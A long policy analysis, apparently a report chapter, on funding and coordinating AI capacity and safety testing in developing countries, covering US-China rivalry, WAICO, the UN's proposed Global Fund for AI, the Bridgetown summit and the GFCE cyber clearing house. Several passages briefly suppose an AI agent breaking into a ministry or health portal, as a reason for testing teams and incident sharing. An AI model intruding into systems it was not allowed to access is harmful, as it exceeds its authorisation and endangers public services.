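The US administration promotes exports by arguing that American technology is the best available, that private capital can deliver it faster than aid agencies can, and that countries that don't buy it will come to depend on China. Stanford University figures cited in *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026) support the point about capital. American companies attracted $285.9 billion in private AI investment in 2025, compared with $12.4 billion in China. These figures overstate the American lead because they leave out Chinese state spending, but the gap would still be large if it were included.

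The US administration rejects attempts by international bodies to govern AI centrally, as its representative told the UN Security Council in September 2025. That month the United States also refused to join a declaration by the digital ministers of the G20, a group of large economies that South Africa was chairing.

The disagreement reached a vote on 12 February 2026, when the General Assembly approved the members of its scientific panel on AI. Danish reports 117 votes in favour, two against (the United States and Paraguay) and two abstentions. The other 72 of the 193 member states did not vote. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

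The American objection is stronger against a UN regulator than against this panel. A treaty body with powers over AI companies could be slow, and governments that censor their own citizens would help write its rules. The panel only reviews research and has no such powers. Its reviews are most useful to states that can't do the research themselves, and a country that wants customers in those states gains little by voting against the panel.

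Chinese critics accuse the United States of splitting the world into blocs through export controls and exclusive clubs. One example would be Pax Silica, an American initiative on AI supply chains. The European Union joined it before China invited the European Commission into WAICO, according to Zerkalo.az's *Китай предложил ЕС присоединиться к альянсу в сфере ИИ*. The criticism is partly fair, but WAICO would also become a bloc if only countries friendly to China joined, and China's invitation to the Commission suggests that it recognizes this.

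### Do recipients gain from the rivalry?

In economic theory, recipients should gain from this competition. With two sellers, a government can refuse a bad offer, and each seller has a reason to add training or lower its price. The risks are that the two countries' equipment is incompatible, that the recipient comes to depend on the supplier it picks, and that one power punishes it for choosing the other.

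Recipients worry about becoming dependent on either country. Former Egyptian prime minister Essam Sharaf told a Cairo forum, where most speakers praised Chinese AI, that the technology could make poorer countries more dependent on foreign software, data, computing power and knowledge, according to Global Times' *China provides practical pathway for Global South countries to seize opportunities* (2026). He proposed joint research and training among poorer countries to counter this. Danish adds that the growing number of AI forums, often with overlapping agendas, has tended to push developing countries' priorities aside. A ministry with five AI specialists must now also prepare for meetings in Shanghai and Beijing.

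Kenya shows that a country can take help from both sides, and so far neither power seems to have made it choose. It belongs to the network of AI safety institutes alongside the United States, has Microsoft's backing for new infrastructure, and signed the WAICO agreement in July 2026.

There is less evidence that the rivalry has given Kenya bargaining power, at least over safety. Kenya's government has not announced a contract in which a supplier offered better terms because a rival was bidding, such as a right to test the system in Swahili. Such a contract would be the clearest evidence. The planned safety institute still has no visible budget, although governments on both sides say they support safe AI. More offers have not filled this gap because both powers offer much the same help with using AI.

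In May 2025, Malaysia's deputy communications minister announced that the country would run a national AI system on chips from the Chinese technology company Huawei and models from DeepSeek. American officials took notice immediately, and her office withdrew the remarks within days. In July, Malaysia began requiring permits to export or pass on advanced American AI chips, after complaints that some were reaching China through the region.

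A year later Malaysia was among the first signatories of WAICO. One possible reading is that the United States cares much more about chips than about memberships, so a country can join Chinese organisations freely but faces American pressure if it uses Chinese hardware in a national project. Two cases can't prove this, and Malaysia is an unusually important site for data centres. A country like Lesotho, which also signed in July, may never get enough attention to be pressured, but then it won't get competing offers either.

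American and Chinese AI systems are incompatible mainly in their hardware. Engineers usually write AI software for Nvidia's chips, and moving it to Huawei's takes time and money. A state that builds its tax and health systems on one company's chips will find it expensive to switch to the other's. The problem hardly affects safety testing, because a team can question an American chatbot and a Chinese one without owning either kind of chip.

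A government that downloads an open Chinese model can keep running it after a dispute with Beijing. Its testers can also examine the model without anyone's permission, so a small regulator would probably find it easier to test than a closed American model. But users can remove the open model's safeguards, and there may be no supplier under contract to fix problems. With a closed model, the regulator can complain to the company that supplies it, though the company can change the model without warning or withdraw it.

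Rivalry has one advantage for safety, because each country's evaluators have a strong incentive to look for faults in the other's models. A regulator in a third country that reads both sets of evaluations will learn things that the developers would not have volunteered. Each side will probably say less about faults in its own models.

Small states would gain more from a limited agreement between China and the United States. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club* reports that the two powers announced a dialogue on AI in September 2026. The Chinese institute that criticises American policy also lists capacity-building in Africa, South-East Asia and Latin America as a possible area of cooperation between them. Joint training courses are hard to imagine at present, but both governments could easily promise that their companies will tell any country whose systems an AI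 agent has entered.

### Help from other developing states

A third source of help is other developing states, which face similar shortages of money, data and staff. *South-South AI Collaboration* (Sharma and Munga, 2026) proposed three ways to organise this help. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, published the paper ahead of a summit in India.

- Build on national projects that already work and fit the partner's conditions, instead of starting new ones.
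- Create lasting "practice spaces", where officials, engineers and researchers from several countries test systems and compare what went wrong.
- Pool or align money for infrastructure that several countries share.

Cooperation between developing countries has a mixed record, and one country's methods do not necessarily suit another. From the 1970s, Brazil shared its tropical farming methods with African countries, and yields rose in some regions. Elsewhere the methods strained soil and water until farmers and researchers in Mozambique and Zambia adapted them. India linked its universities and hospitals with African ones through a telecommunications project, which had moderate results but suffered from delays and confusion about who was responsible.

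The same caution applies to India's public computing scheme, which Sharma and Munga present as a model. The government pays for access to about 18,000 specialised chips that private companies own and run, and start-ups and researchers get discounts of up to 40 per cent. India can afford this because it has a large budget and market. Smaller states might do better with South Africa's approach, in which a publicly owned computing centre also serves researchers in neighbouring countries.

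LatAm-GPT, a Latin American language model coordinated by a Chilean research centre, has a data-sharing arrangement that is more useful for safety. More than 30 institutions have contributed text under licences that let the project use the data while each institution keeps control of its own. Countries could share test questions on the same terms. For example, a health ministry in Peru could contribute questions in Quechua about medicines, allow Bolivia to use them, and still stop a company from training its chatbot on them.

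None of Carnegie's three proposals is specifically about safety, but the practice spaces could be. Officials from four ministries could bring the chatbots they are about to buy, spend a week testing each other's, and take the results home, instead of holding another conference. The cost would be travel, access to the models and a few graders.

### Fudan University's four types of country

To consider who could cooperate with whom, Cai and Guan sort developing countries into four types, based on what they can do and what they want from AI governance. Their report comes from a research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, appeared at the conference where Xi opened WAICO, and describes China's approach more favourably than America's. The last column of the table below is an inference about safety and is not part of their typology.

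| Type | Examples in Cai and Guan | Safety help that would probably suit it |
|---|---|---|
| Development-first | Most African Union members | Paid testers for AI in health, farming and public services |
| Rule-balancing | The South-East Asian association ASEAN | Common test methods that each member can adopt voluntarily |
| Sovereignty-shaping | India, Brazil, the UAE and Saudi Arabia | Access to models and exchange of experts, with little need for grants |
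| External-embedding | Pacific and Caribbean island states | Ready-made contract clauses and a regional testing team |

The typology is useful because poorer countries are often treated as one recipient. It explains, for example, why advice that suits Brazil would be too much for Dominica to carry out. But the types mostly follow regions, which hides large differences within each type. ASEAN includes both Singapore, which leads joint tests of AI models, and Laos, while Kenya and Lesotho would both count as development-first.

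Cai and Guan measure capability in five fields: infrastructure, research, capital, skills, and institutions and regulation. The last includes strategies, data protection laws and regulatory sandboxes, but none of the indicators they list measures whether a country can test a model. The UN's five tiers also leave this out. The omission is odd because Cai and Guan conclude that real inclusion means enabling countries to "genuinely evaluate models" and regulate what they buy, and that a place on a list of signatories is easy to give. The remark about signatories is pointed, since they published it in Shanghai the month that WAICO collected its signatures.

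They also doubt that developing countries will soon form a third power in AI, since their abilities, suppliers and preferences differ too much. They expect looser cooperation on particular problems, such as affordable computing, open models and data in local languages. This looks right. Brazil, Kenya and Malaysia all signed the WAICO agreement, but Brazil runs a national supercomputer with American chips, Kenya is looking for investors, and Malaysia has to keep Washington's trust. These countries could agree on a set of test questions more easily than on a common foreign policy.

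A safety team would benefit directly from Cai and Guan's recommendation to write clauses against lock-in into agreements with foreign suppliers. Such a clause could give the ministry the right to move its data to another supplier in a usable format and to keep its test results when it leaves. The advice is more credible coming from a Chinese university because the clause would bind Huawei as much as Microsoft.

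Regions could also recognise each other's testing tools. Kenya and Tanzania, which have both signed the WAICO agreement, could start by accepting each other's Swahili test results for any chatbot version that both countries use. They could ask China to give some of its training places to their graders and ask an American company for computing credits.

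## The United Nations plan: a fund, a funders' platform and a network of centres

Kenya can ask China for training places and an American company for computing credits because China and the United States both want access to its market. Smaller and poorer states get fewer such offers. In July 2025 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed three ways to help them: a Global Fund for AI worth $1 billion to $3 billion, a platform where existing funders would coordinate their plans, and a network of national centres for training and research. The network started work in 2026, but the fund still has no named donors. If the fund opens as proposed, it will pay mainly for computing power, data and skills.

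A UN advisory body had recommended a global fund in September 2024. It found that no existing fund had the size and mandate to "put a floor under the AI divide" by giving every country at least enough capacity to adapt AI models and join international work on them. In the same month, governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital policy, and asked Guterres for financing options. The United Nations' *Objective 5.9* required these options to be voluntary, which ruled out a tax, and to complement the UN's existing funds.

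### Five tiers and a minimum capacity

Guterres's report (A/79/966) starts from the idea that a country's level of AI development determines what kind of finance it can use. The United Nations describes five tiers of "AI maturity".

| Tier | Typical position | Most likely finance |
|---|---|---|
| 0, "AI nascent" | No strategy, or no plan for carrying it out; unreliable power and internet; very few specialists | National budget, aid and philanthropy |
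| 1, "AI experimenters" | Basic computing in universities or ministries; pilots in health, education and farming | National budget, aid and philanthropy |
| 2, "AI ready" | A national data centre or computing cluster; some start-ups | Development loans mixed with grants and private money |
| 3, "AI-enabled" | Wide use of AI in government and business; a skilled workforce | The same mix, with more private money |
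| 4, "AI developers" | Companies and laboratories that train large models | Private investors and lenders |

To move from tier 0 to tier 1, a country needs what the UN calls a "minimum irreducible" capacity in six areas: skills, computing power, data, models, a national strategy and international cooperation. The government would write a strategy with a timetable and set up a national AI centre to manage shared computers, find out what ministries need and run training. Cloud services could supply most of the computing power. The UN expects this to be enough for officials to try out AI in public services, regulators to write better-informed rules and diplomats to take a real part in talks on standards.

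The UN also expects the minimum to be about the same size in every country at first. This is plausible for a testing team, because checking a chatbot in one language takes as many questions in Tuvalu as in Ethiopia, but it is less plausible for skills. Ethiopia has more than 10,000 times as many people as Tuvalu, so a package large enough to train much of Tuvalu's civil service would reach only a tiny share of Ethiopia's.

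### Forty-eight states and four risks

The UN counts 92 vulnerable states, which are least developed countries, landlocked developing countries or small island developing states. Recent funding announcements might miss the 48 outside Africa, including Jamaica and Barbados.

This warning is useful, but it compares announcements instead of payments. The 44 vulnerable states in Africa count as covered because governments resolved to create the $60 billion African fund, but that doesn't mean any of them has received money. One of the 48 states may also get help that nobody announces as AI finance, as Jamaica did from UNESCO. A list of what each country received last year would be more useful to a donor deciding where to start.

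The UN sees four risks as announcements multiply: duplicated work, competition between funds, projects that do not match what countries need, and a lack of agreement on which measures close the gaps.

Lack of agreement on what works is probably the hardest problem to fix. Even if donors stop duplicating each other's work, they still have to choose between, for example, a computing cluster and fifty scholarships, with little evidence about which does more good. Even in Guterres's report, the main evidence that technical assistance works is the unexplained 87 per cent figure for GIZ's course.

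A global fund would reduce duplication if donors paid into it instead of running their own projects. If they did both, it would be one more fund competing for money.

### How the fund would work

The Global Fund for AI would be a pooled fund. An administrator would hold the money, and a steering committee of donors, UN bodies, representatives of recipients and others would guide the fund's decisions. Independent technical panels would assess proposals. A separate advisory group would let smaller donors and civil society comment without letting commercial interests dominate.

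The UN wants contributions and decisions to be public. But the fund would report its spending only as a total, so outsiders might not see how much went to testers and how much to computers. A breakdown by country and purpose would be an easy improvement.

The UN's model is the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which has paid out more than $65 billion since 2002 and works in over 100 countries. The Global Fund makes grants in four steps.

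1. A committee of people from the recipient country, called a country coordinating mechanism, designs a programme.
2. Independent specialists review the proposal.
3. The fund releases money as the country meets agreed targets and shows that it has spent earlier payments properly.
4. Monitors in the country and an independent inspector general check the results.

The first step fits the principle of country ownership well, although a ministry with five AI specialists would have to lend one of them to the committee.

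The third step is harder to apply to AI. A health programme can count the patients it treats, but in AI what is easy to count is often a poor measure of capacity. The UN also suggests that creditors could cancel debts in return for spending on AI, with milestones such as a minimum of computing infrastructure, a certain number of trained AI professionals, and a national strategy by a deadline. A scheme that paid by the number of people trained might have given Kenya a large payment for its 40,000 trainees even if the country was still short of experts.

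A good safety milestone would show whether officials can do a particular task. For example, the fund could pay once a health ministry had tested a named chatbot in two national languages, published the failure rate and recorded what it decided to do. The technical panel could then check the result by asking the chatbot a sample of the same questions. Payment should not depend on a low failure rate, because that would give testers a reason to ask easy questions.

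Linking money to results can also hurt the weakest recipients. If a country misses a target because its only engineer has left, the fund would withhold the money needed to hire another. It could avoid this by guaranteeing salaries for the first two years and tying only the rest of the grant to results.

The fund would help a first group of countries move from tier 0 to tier 1 in two to four years, and would close once it had met its goals. Planning to close it is sensible because this discourages the fund from continuing mainly for the sake of its staff. But the timetable is short, given that GIZ found national AI strategies alone took three to four years in several countries. Recipients should therefore agree at the start when testers' salaries will move to the national budget.

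### How much money the plan could raise

If the fund shared $1 billion equally among the 92 vulnerable states, each would get about $10.9 million, or $2.7 million a year over four years. With $3 billion, each would get about $32.6 million, or $8.2 million a year. The fund would not divide its money equally, because it would begin with the least prepared countries. If it helped only half of the 92, the amounts would double.

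These sums are too small for a large data centre but more than enough for a testing team. A team of five, estimated earlier to cost $1 million over four years, would use about 9 per cent of a country's share of the smaller fund and 3 per cent of its share of the larger one.

Guterres hopes to raise part of the money from technology companies. A group of large platforms would voluntarily donate 0.01 to 0.05 per cent of the value of certain transactions. He does not say which companies or transactions, so the volumes in this table are assumptions.

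| Assumed transactions per year | Raised at 0.01 per cent | Raised at 0.05 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $20 million | $100 million |
| $1 trillion | $100 million | $500 million |
| $5 trillion | $500 million | $2.5 billion |

With $1 trillion of transactions a year, companies would take six years to raise $3 billion at the higher rate and 30 years at the lower one.

According to the United Nations, customers and shareholders would hardly notice the contribution. Customers would pay at most five cents on a $100 purchase, even if companies passed on the full cost. Shareholders might notice it, because many platforms keep only a small part of each transaction. At the higher rate, a payment company that keeps 0.5 per cent would lose a tenth of its revenue, while a marketplace that keeps 10 per cent would lose only half a per cent of its revenue. Marketplaces would therefore be easier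 to persuade.

The UN's precedent is a charge on airline tickets that has raised more than $2.5 billion for the health organisation Unitaid since 2006, about $130 million a year. But governments made passengers pay that charge. A voluntary scheme depends on each company agreeing to join even if its rivals stay out, and any company can leave after a bad year.

Another option is to sell bonds. Donor governments would make legally binding promises to pay over 10 to 20 years, and investors would provide the money upfront in return for those payments. This method nearly doubled the funding of Gavi, an international vaccine alliance, in its first five years. It suits vaccines because children benefit from early protection for decades. The UN suggests using it for data centres, but the case for that is less convincing because the chips would be out of date long before donors finished paying for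 them. Bonds also only bring aid forward, so donors still have to commit the money.

### A platform without money of its own

The second part of the plan is a coordination platform, which would be useful even if the fund never opened. The United Nations gives it four functions.

- **Agreeing on direction.** Funders would set common goals and write a charter that covers who does what and in what order.
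- **Coordinating projects.** Major donors would meet every quarter to share upcoming commitments, remove overlaps and look for projects to finance together.
- **Finding projects.** The platform would help governments to describe their needs, and would match good proposals with funders.
- **Checking results.** Funders would use common measures, and the platform would publish a yearly report and assess which projects were likely to work.

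Each funder would keep control of its own decisions, and the platform itself would not finance anything, which makes it easier to join. An aid agency answers to its parliament and a development bank has its own lending rules, but both can share a list of planned projects without changing those arrangements. Because the platform would have no budget, it also would not compete with its members for donations.

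The platform's drawback is that it can only identify gaps. If the quarterly meeting shows that nobody pays for testing in Jamaica, a member still has to volunteer to fund it. A public list of the projects that members had merged, moved or dropped because of what they learned at the meetings would therefore be a better measure of success than the number of meetings.

The AI for Development Funders Collaborative already does some of this work for a smaller group. Guterres wants the UN to work with foundations active in the field, and building on the collaborative would be quicker than setting up a second forum. The UN could bring in the African Development Bank, UNDP and several recipient governments, which the collaborative does not list as members. A finance ministry could then see what several donors were planning for its country before they sent separate missions.

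The UN would also match countries with offers of help in kind, such as computing credits, courses and datasets. Companies would offer these at a reduced price and gain "access to emerging markets and talent pools" in return. The companies' motives are openly stated, but this exchange is a bad basis for training regulators. A company that trains a testing team should at least have no say in which products the team tests.

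### The network of centres

Guterres ended his report by inviting governments to create centres that would exchange expertise in a UN-supported network. Alriyadh Daily's *Saudi Arabia, Kenya Call for Inclusive AI Capacity-Building at High-Level UNGA Event* describes how Saudi Arabia and Kenya took up the idea at the General Assembly and recruited other governments.

A government joins by nominating an institution, usually one that already exists. India chose the engineering university IIT Madras, according to Chemindigest's *IIT-Madras Selected as UN COE for AI by India*. Brazil chose the federal universities of Pernambuco and Rio Grande do Sul. Using an existing institution is fast and cheap because nobody has to construct a building or appoint a director. But a nomination gives little information about what a centre can do for a foreign ministry.

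By February 2026, 14 countries had nominated institutions, according to Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity* (2026). Six were in Africa (Kenya, Rwanda, Ethiopia, Senegal, Guinea and South Africa) and five in Asia (India, China, Vietnam, Saudi Arabia and Kazakhstan). The others were Brazil, Slovakia, and Trinidad and Tobago. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *UN-promoted global AI network established in Geneva* (2026) reports that 19 countries and organisations signed a cooperation framework when the network formally opened on 5 July. Later that month, Guterres said that more than 20 countries had nominated centres, according to Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*. In November he told the Bridgetown summit that the network had 27 centres in five regions, according to the Emirati news agency WAM (2026).

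The network has clearly grown, but the earlier figure of 14 is for countries and the later figure of 27 is for centres. Brazil has two centres, so the 14 countries already had at least 15 in February.

Membership also does not yet closely match need. Six of the 14 countries are among the UN's 92 vulnerable states. Only two of those six, Kazakhstan and Trinidad and Tobago, are outside Africa, where 48 of the 92 are located. A country with no suitable university may need the network most but have no institution to nominate. The members are preparing instructions to help such countries set up a centre.

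So far, the network has mostly worked on its own organisation. Members agreed on how to cooperate, held workshops, including one in Dakar with six centres, and developed an "offer sheet" listing the services each centre can provide. The offer sheet is practical, but it would be more useful if ministries filled in a matching sheet of what they need. Otherwise, the centres may offer courses they already teach.

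Individual members provided much of the training that speakers describe as the network's success. In the year before the network opened, Fudan University's centre in Shanghai taught AI ethics, security governance and international cooperation to officials and researchers from developing countries.

Saudi Arabia's Women Elevate programme also predates the opening. Digital Watch reports that 29,000 women registered in one year and that 6,000 from 86 countries finished the 26-hour course. It gives the completion rate as 89 per cent, although 6,000 is only 21 per cent of 29,000. The 89 per cent rate probably covers only those who started, and some of the others may still have been waiting for a place. The course leads to a basic Microsoft certificate and is a reasonable introduction to AI, but it does not prepare anyone to test a medical chatbot.

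The network can still help if members adapt each other's courses. Kenya has already used the Saudi programme to train more than 300 women in its foreign ministry. A centre in Senegal could adapt another member's course on testing, translate the exercises into Wolof and teach officials from neighbouring countries. No centre has announced such a course, and the launch announcement does not list testing among the planned activities.

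The UN also needs to sort out overlaps among its own bodies. The United Nations University (UNU) runs a separate Global AI Network that includes capacity-building partnerships, and UNESCO has affiliated centres, one of which runs the Saudi programme. China supports the new network but has also founded WAICO, which plans to build capacity too. The same few professors could end up attending meetings for all four groups. A shared calendar and a single public list of courses would cost almost nothing.

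### The Bridgetown summit

By the time the network opened, Guterres had raised the fund's target to $3 billion, the top of his original range. He asked for that amount in February 2026 at a summit in New Delhi, saying it was less than one per cent of a single technology company's annual revenue (UN News, *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund*, 2026). That is true only of companies with annual revenue above $300 billion, and the comparison shows that the fund is affordable but not who would pay for it. In July, a year after his report described the fund, he said in Shanghai that he would soon present recommendations for it.

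The summit in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026 was Guterres's last major opportunity to find donors. He and Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, hosted ministers, companies, scientists and heads of AI safety institutes. Interest in AI had risen sharply. UN technology envoy Amandeep Singh Gill told the podcast host Mark Leon Goldberg that 135 leaders had mentioned AI in their speeches at the General Assembly in September, up from about 50 a year earlier.

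The organisers did not plan a treaty or a negotiated text. Instead, the hosts issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. Xinhua reports that it urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in poorer countries. Alongside it, Guterres asked governments for a multilateral framework to manage AI risks. As allAfrica reports, this would include:

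- shared safety measures, safeguards and standards;
- common approaches to testing;
- basic transparency requirements;
- independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models;
- support so that every country can carry out the rest.

Guterres also wants countries to share information about serious incidents and near misses. For a small ministry, this could be the most valuable part. If officials were warned that an AI agent had entered another country's health portal, they would know what to look for in their own logs, even if they could not investigate the agent.

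In one report he asked governments to begin discussing the framework, but in others he asked them to develop it within a year. Gill expects the work to continue at a UN dialogue in New York in May 2027, a Swiss summit in June and a G20 summit in Manchester in December, a few weeks after the one-year deadline would expire.

The hosts' declaration is a political appeal without firm financial commitments, according to Berliner Zeitung. It seeks about $3 billion in initial pledges for the fund but names no donors. It is unclear which governments have formally joined the appeal, and there is no evidence of commitments from the United States or China.

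The United States seems unlikely to contribute, since it voted against the UN's scientific panel on AI. China may be more willing. Its representative in Geneva said that China supports AI governance within the UN (People's Government of Hunan Province, *China Attends Launch of Global AI Capacity Development Network*, 2026). But China can gain more influence by spending the same money on WAICO, which it hosts.

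Guterres leaves office at the end of December, little more than a month after the summit. He plans to advise his successor to give particular attention to the control of AI, according to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*. The UN's technology office and the network of centres can continue without him, but the fund is more vulnerable. In the Global Digital Compact, governments asked only for a report on financing options, and the UN marked that task complete when Guterres submitted it. His successor could therefore drop the fund without breaking any promise to the General Assembly.

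### How much of the plan concerns safety

The summit dealt with safety, but the fund its hosts promoted is mostly for general AI capacity. When Guterres asked for the $3 billion in New Delhi, he said it would build "skills, data, affordable computing power and inclusive ecosystems". In Bridgetown, Mottley similarly asked for investment in local infrastructure, diverse datasets and workforce training, according to TechCentral.ie's *UN chief Guterres calls for global framework to manage risks*.

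The six parts of the UN's minimum capacity do not include a team that tests AI systems or handles incidents. If the fund divided its money equally among the six, skills, strategies and international cooperation would together get half. If a quarter of that half reached regulators and testers, and nothing from the other three parts did, safety would get roughly an eighth of the total, or $125 million to $375 million. The real share would probably be lower, because computers cost much more than strategies.

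The order of the tiers is a bigger problem than the amount. In the UN's description, laws on discrimination, privacy, security and accountability become part of the path only when a country moves from tier 2 to tier 3, when it already has a national data centre and start-ups. This order makes some sense for countries that build their own AI, but people in tier 0 countries already use foreign chatbots, and an AI agent can break into a ministry that has no strategy.

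The UN's emphasis on general capacity is defensible, because testers need a working internet connection and some technical training, and a dataset of local speech can later provide test questions. The national AI centre proposed for tier 0 could also employ testers. At Bridgetown, Guterres spoke of helping every country test whether AI is safe in its own conditions, and the UN panel's brief the day before recommended tests in local languages.

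But an overlap does not ensure that anyone gets hired, as Kenya's experience with its planned safety institute suggests. The UN could address this with a small change to the plan, adding a seventh part to the minimum capacity, a staffed public team with the legal authority to test AI systems and respond to incidents. A team of five in each of the 92 vulnerable states would cost about $92 million over four years, or 3 per cent of a $3 billion fund.

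This would also connect the two halves of the Bridgetown appeal. Under the framework, every country would be asked to test and report, but the fund's current description does not include paying anyone to do so.

### A new fund or the existing ones?

The best argument for a new fund is that the market will not reach the poorest countries. Private investors rarely lend to tiers 0 and 1, and regional funds leave out states outside favoured regions. The UN's advisory body also found existing UN funds badly suited to the task. It mentioned the Joint Sustainable Development Goals Fund, which supports projects in many fields and has a section for digital work. Such funds have limited AI expertise, struggle to raise money from companies, and do not always pay governments directly.

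A single fund could also spare recipients much of the paperwork, and an official in Vanuatu would no longer have to look for a donor interested in the Pacific. A large fund could commit to paying salaries for several years, which most project grants do not.

The UN's own account supports the case for using existing funds. In it, the UN says that development banks and others already use grants, co-financing and payments linked to results, and could expand these for AI. The UN also warns of the fragmentation that followed when governments created many separate climate funds. A new fund would need an administrator, a steering committee, technical panels and an advisory group before it could pay any testers. If running costs were 8 per cent, a $1 billion fund would spend $80 million on them, enough to pay for 80 testing teams for four years. Existing funds have running costs too, so using them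 would save only part of this.

Supporters of a new fund could reply that old institutions change slowly and that AI would compete with roads, schools and clinics for their money. A separate fund with its own name might attract technology companies and foundations that would never pay into a general UN account. In health, the Global Fund grew very large.

This reply would be more persuasive if donors had come forward. The idea has been public since September 2024, but the hosts of a summit held partly to promote it could not name a donor. Potential donors may be waiting for others to go first, but a more modest proposal would be a better way to find out whether they are.

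Foundations are one possible source of funding. At a meeting in New York in September, Badr Jafar, a UAE envoy for business and philanthropy, said that philanthropy should "fund what others will not", including independent evaluation of AI. Gulf News' *AI investment boom leaves social impact behind* (2026) reports that Bill Gates and representatives of Microsoft and G42 took part. Foundations could pay for evaluators through a UN account that companies do not control, since companies should not choose who evaluates their products.

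On balance, donors should start with a small, separate account for AI safety inside an existing UN fund. The account should open first to the 48 vulnerable states outside Africa. With $48 million, it would pay for 48 five-person teams for four years. Several island states could share a team and spend the savings on tests in more languages.

To answer the advisory body's complaints, the host fund would have to agree to pay governments directly and hire AI specialists to review their proposals. African states could join as soon as more money arrived, since many of them have not received anything from the larger fund either. If there were then more good proposals than money to fund them, Guterres's successor could show donors a list of named teams waiting for funding, which would be a stronger argument for $3 billion than the present one.

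## The Global Forum on Cyber Expertise: matching requests with donors

A UN account for AI safety would need a way to identify which ministries want testers and which donors already help them. Governments have tried to do this for cyber security since 2015, when the Netherlands led the creation of the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise (GFCE). The Forum keeps a public database of projects, runs working groups where donors and experts share information, and operates a clearing house that looks for someone to meet a country's request. These tools have made it easier to see who is working where. But the clearing house seems to complete very few cases, and donors' projects still overlap after a decade of coordination.

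### How cyber assistance became crowded

*Between Ambition and Pragmatism*, a study for the EU Institute for Security Studies (Barmpaliou and Pawlak, 2025), describes how several professions separately began helping poorer countries. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, started cybercrime projects in the early 2000s, and the US State Department followed in 2004. ITU began cyber capacity-building in 2010, Britain in 2012 and the European Union in 2013. Development banks became more active after 2015.

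Police and prosecutors tended to work with their foreign counterparts, and diplomats with theirs. A country's justice ministry, telecoms regulator and foreign ministry could therefore each have a foreign cyber project without knowing about the other two. Many donors also neglected the national planning authorities, which might have told them about the other projects.

Even a single donor's programmes could be hard to track. The State Department ran one programme in its law enforcement bureau and another in its cyber bureau, while its regional bureaus had separate funds. From 2018 it also chaired a partnership with USAID that involved ten other departments and agencies.

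South-East Asia gained three regional cyber centres in four years. Japan helped set up one in Bangkok in 2018, Singapore opened its own in 2019, and the region's defence ministers approved a third in 2021. South Korea added a training programme in 2023. Barmpaliou and Pawlak describe the centres as complementary, and the defence centre has a different audience, but the centres in Bangkok and Singapore train people from the same countries.

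Barmpaliou and Pawlak sort the organisations in this field by what they do.

- Funders include governments, development banks, foundations and companies.
- Partner countries receive the help, mostly through ministries, police forces and incident response teams.
- Implementers carry out the projects. They range from UN agencies and universities to consultancies and defence companies.
- Hybrid bodies such as the GFCE connect the others.
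- Some countries, including Brazil, India and Morocco, both give and receive help.

The categories overlap a good deal. Many governments have their own cyber agencies deliver the projects they fund. The partner country then gets trainers who do the same job in their own country, but these agencies often have little experience managing projects abroad.

### The Forum and its database

The Forum started with 42 members in 2015 and had 84 members and 28 partners in 2019, according to a GFCE presentation. By 2025 it had more than 260 members and partners, including governments, companies and universities (GFCE). It is a coordination platform, so members keep control of their own money. The Dutch foreign ministry committed several years of funding to the secretariat, and other donors can now pay into a foundation that supports it.

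The GFCE has five working groups, which cover national strategies, incident response and critical infrastructure, cybercrime, culture and skills, and emerging technologies. In the GFCE's *Global Cyber Expertise Magazine* (2025), Kleé Aiken, who chairs the incident response group, writes that many people once thought small countries could not maintain a national incident response team. Several in the Pacific and the Caribbean now do, using cheaper methods adapted to local conditions. Aiken does not say how many, but their experience is a reason to question the assumption that a small state could never test AI systems.

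In 2021 the group on strategies published an overview of the tools for assessing a country's cyber capacity, such as Oxford University's maturity model. The need for an overview suggests that there are probably too many of these tools, and UNESCO, UNDP and ITU have already begun to create the same problem in AI with their own assessments.

The Forum's database, the Cybil portal, opened in 2019 and by early 2025 listed close to 950 projects and 400 tools and publications. More than 4,000 people a month used it in 2022, according to GFCE's *Annual Report 2022* (2025). A donor planning a mission to Freetown can check Cybil Portal's *Sierra Leone* page for projects to contact before travelling. The page showed a few projects and a count of 25 others, but some of these are worldwide schemes that include Sierra Leone, so the number overstates how many teams work there.

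The organisations that run the projects provide most of the updates. They have a reason to add a new project, because the entry advertises it, but little reason to update the entry years later if nobody used the results. The portal's manager accepts corrections but does not guarantee that entries are accurate or complete. Donors could improve the database cheaply by withholding the last payment on a project until the implementer had added its cost and results.

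Language is another limitation. Barmpaliou and Pawlak note that the resources on Cybil and similar sites come mainly from rich countries and are almost all in English. A French-speaking official in Dakar who wants to know what worked in Abidjan may find an English summary by a European contractor.

The Forum has regional hubs or liaisons in Africa, the Americas and the Caribbean, Europe, the Pacific and South-East Asia. A grant from the Gates Foundation helped it set up an African coordination committee in 2021. The Forum's *Implementation Plan 2025-2027* (2025) prioritises regional work and gives all the hubs one operating model, with performance indicators and yearly reviews. The regional focus is sensible because neighbouring countries often have similar needs and one regional meeting can replace several national ones.

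### From a request to a project

GFCE's *Clearing house* page explains how a country gets help.

1. A government that belongs to the Forum, or is about to join, sends a request to the secretariat. It must come from a senior official with political responsibility for cyber security.
2. The secretariat shares the request with the working groups, whose members know what help is available.
3. If enough members are interested, the secretariat may call a "Friends of" meeting, where the country presents its needs to possible funders and providers.
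4. The country chooses its providers and works with them directly. It is responsible for decisions about the project and its results.

This procedure respects country ownership better than most of the AI assistance described so far, because the government's request comes first and the government can turn down a provider it doesn't want. Asking for a senior signature also makes it less likely that two ministries will request the same project.

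However, the clearing house depends on members volunteering to pay. If no member wants to fund a request, it stays pending, with no deadline for a reply.

Three people with experience of the clearing house described its weaknesses in May 2020, according to GFCE's *CCB Clearing House Mechanism and Lessons Learnt* (2020). Sanusi Drammeh, an official from The Gambia, said the process was lengthy and suggested that countries get a formal response. Daniela Schnidrig of Global Partners Digital, a British organisation that helped Sierra Leone, said the Forum needed more staff for the work. Hein Dries, who worked on a project covering 16 West African countries, advised breaking large requests into small parts that a donor could manage, and said a regional project was sometimes better than a national one.

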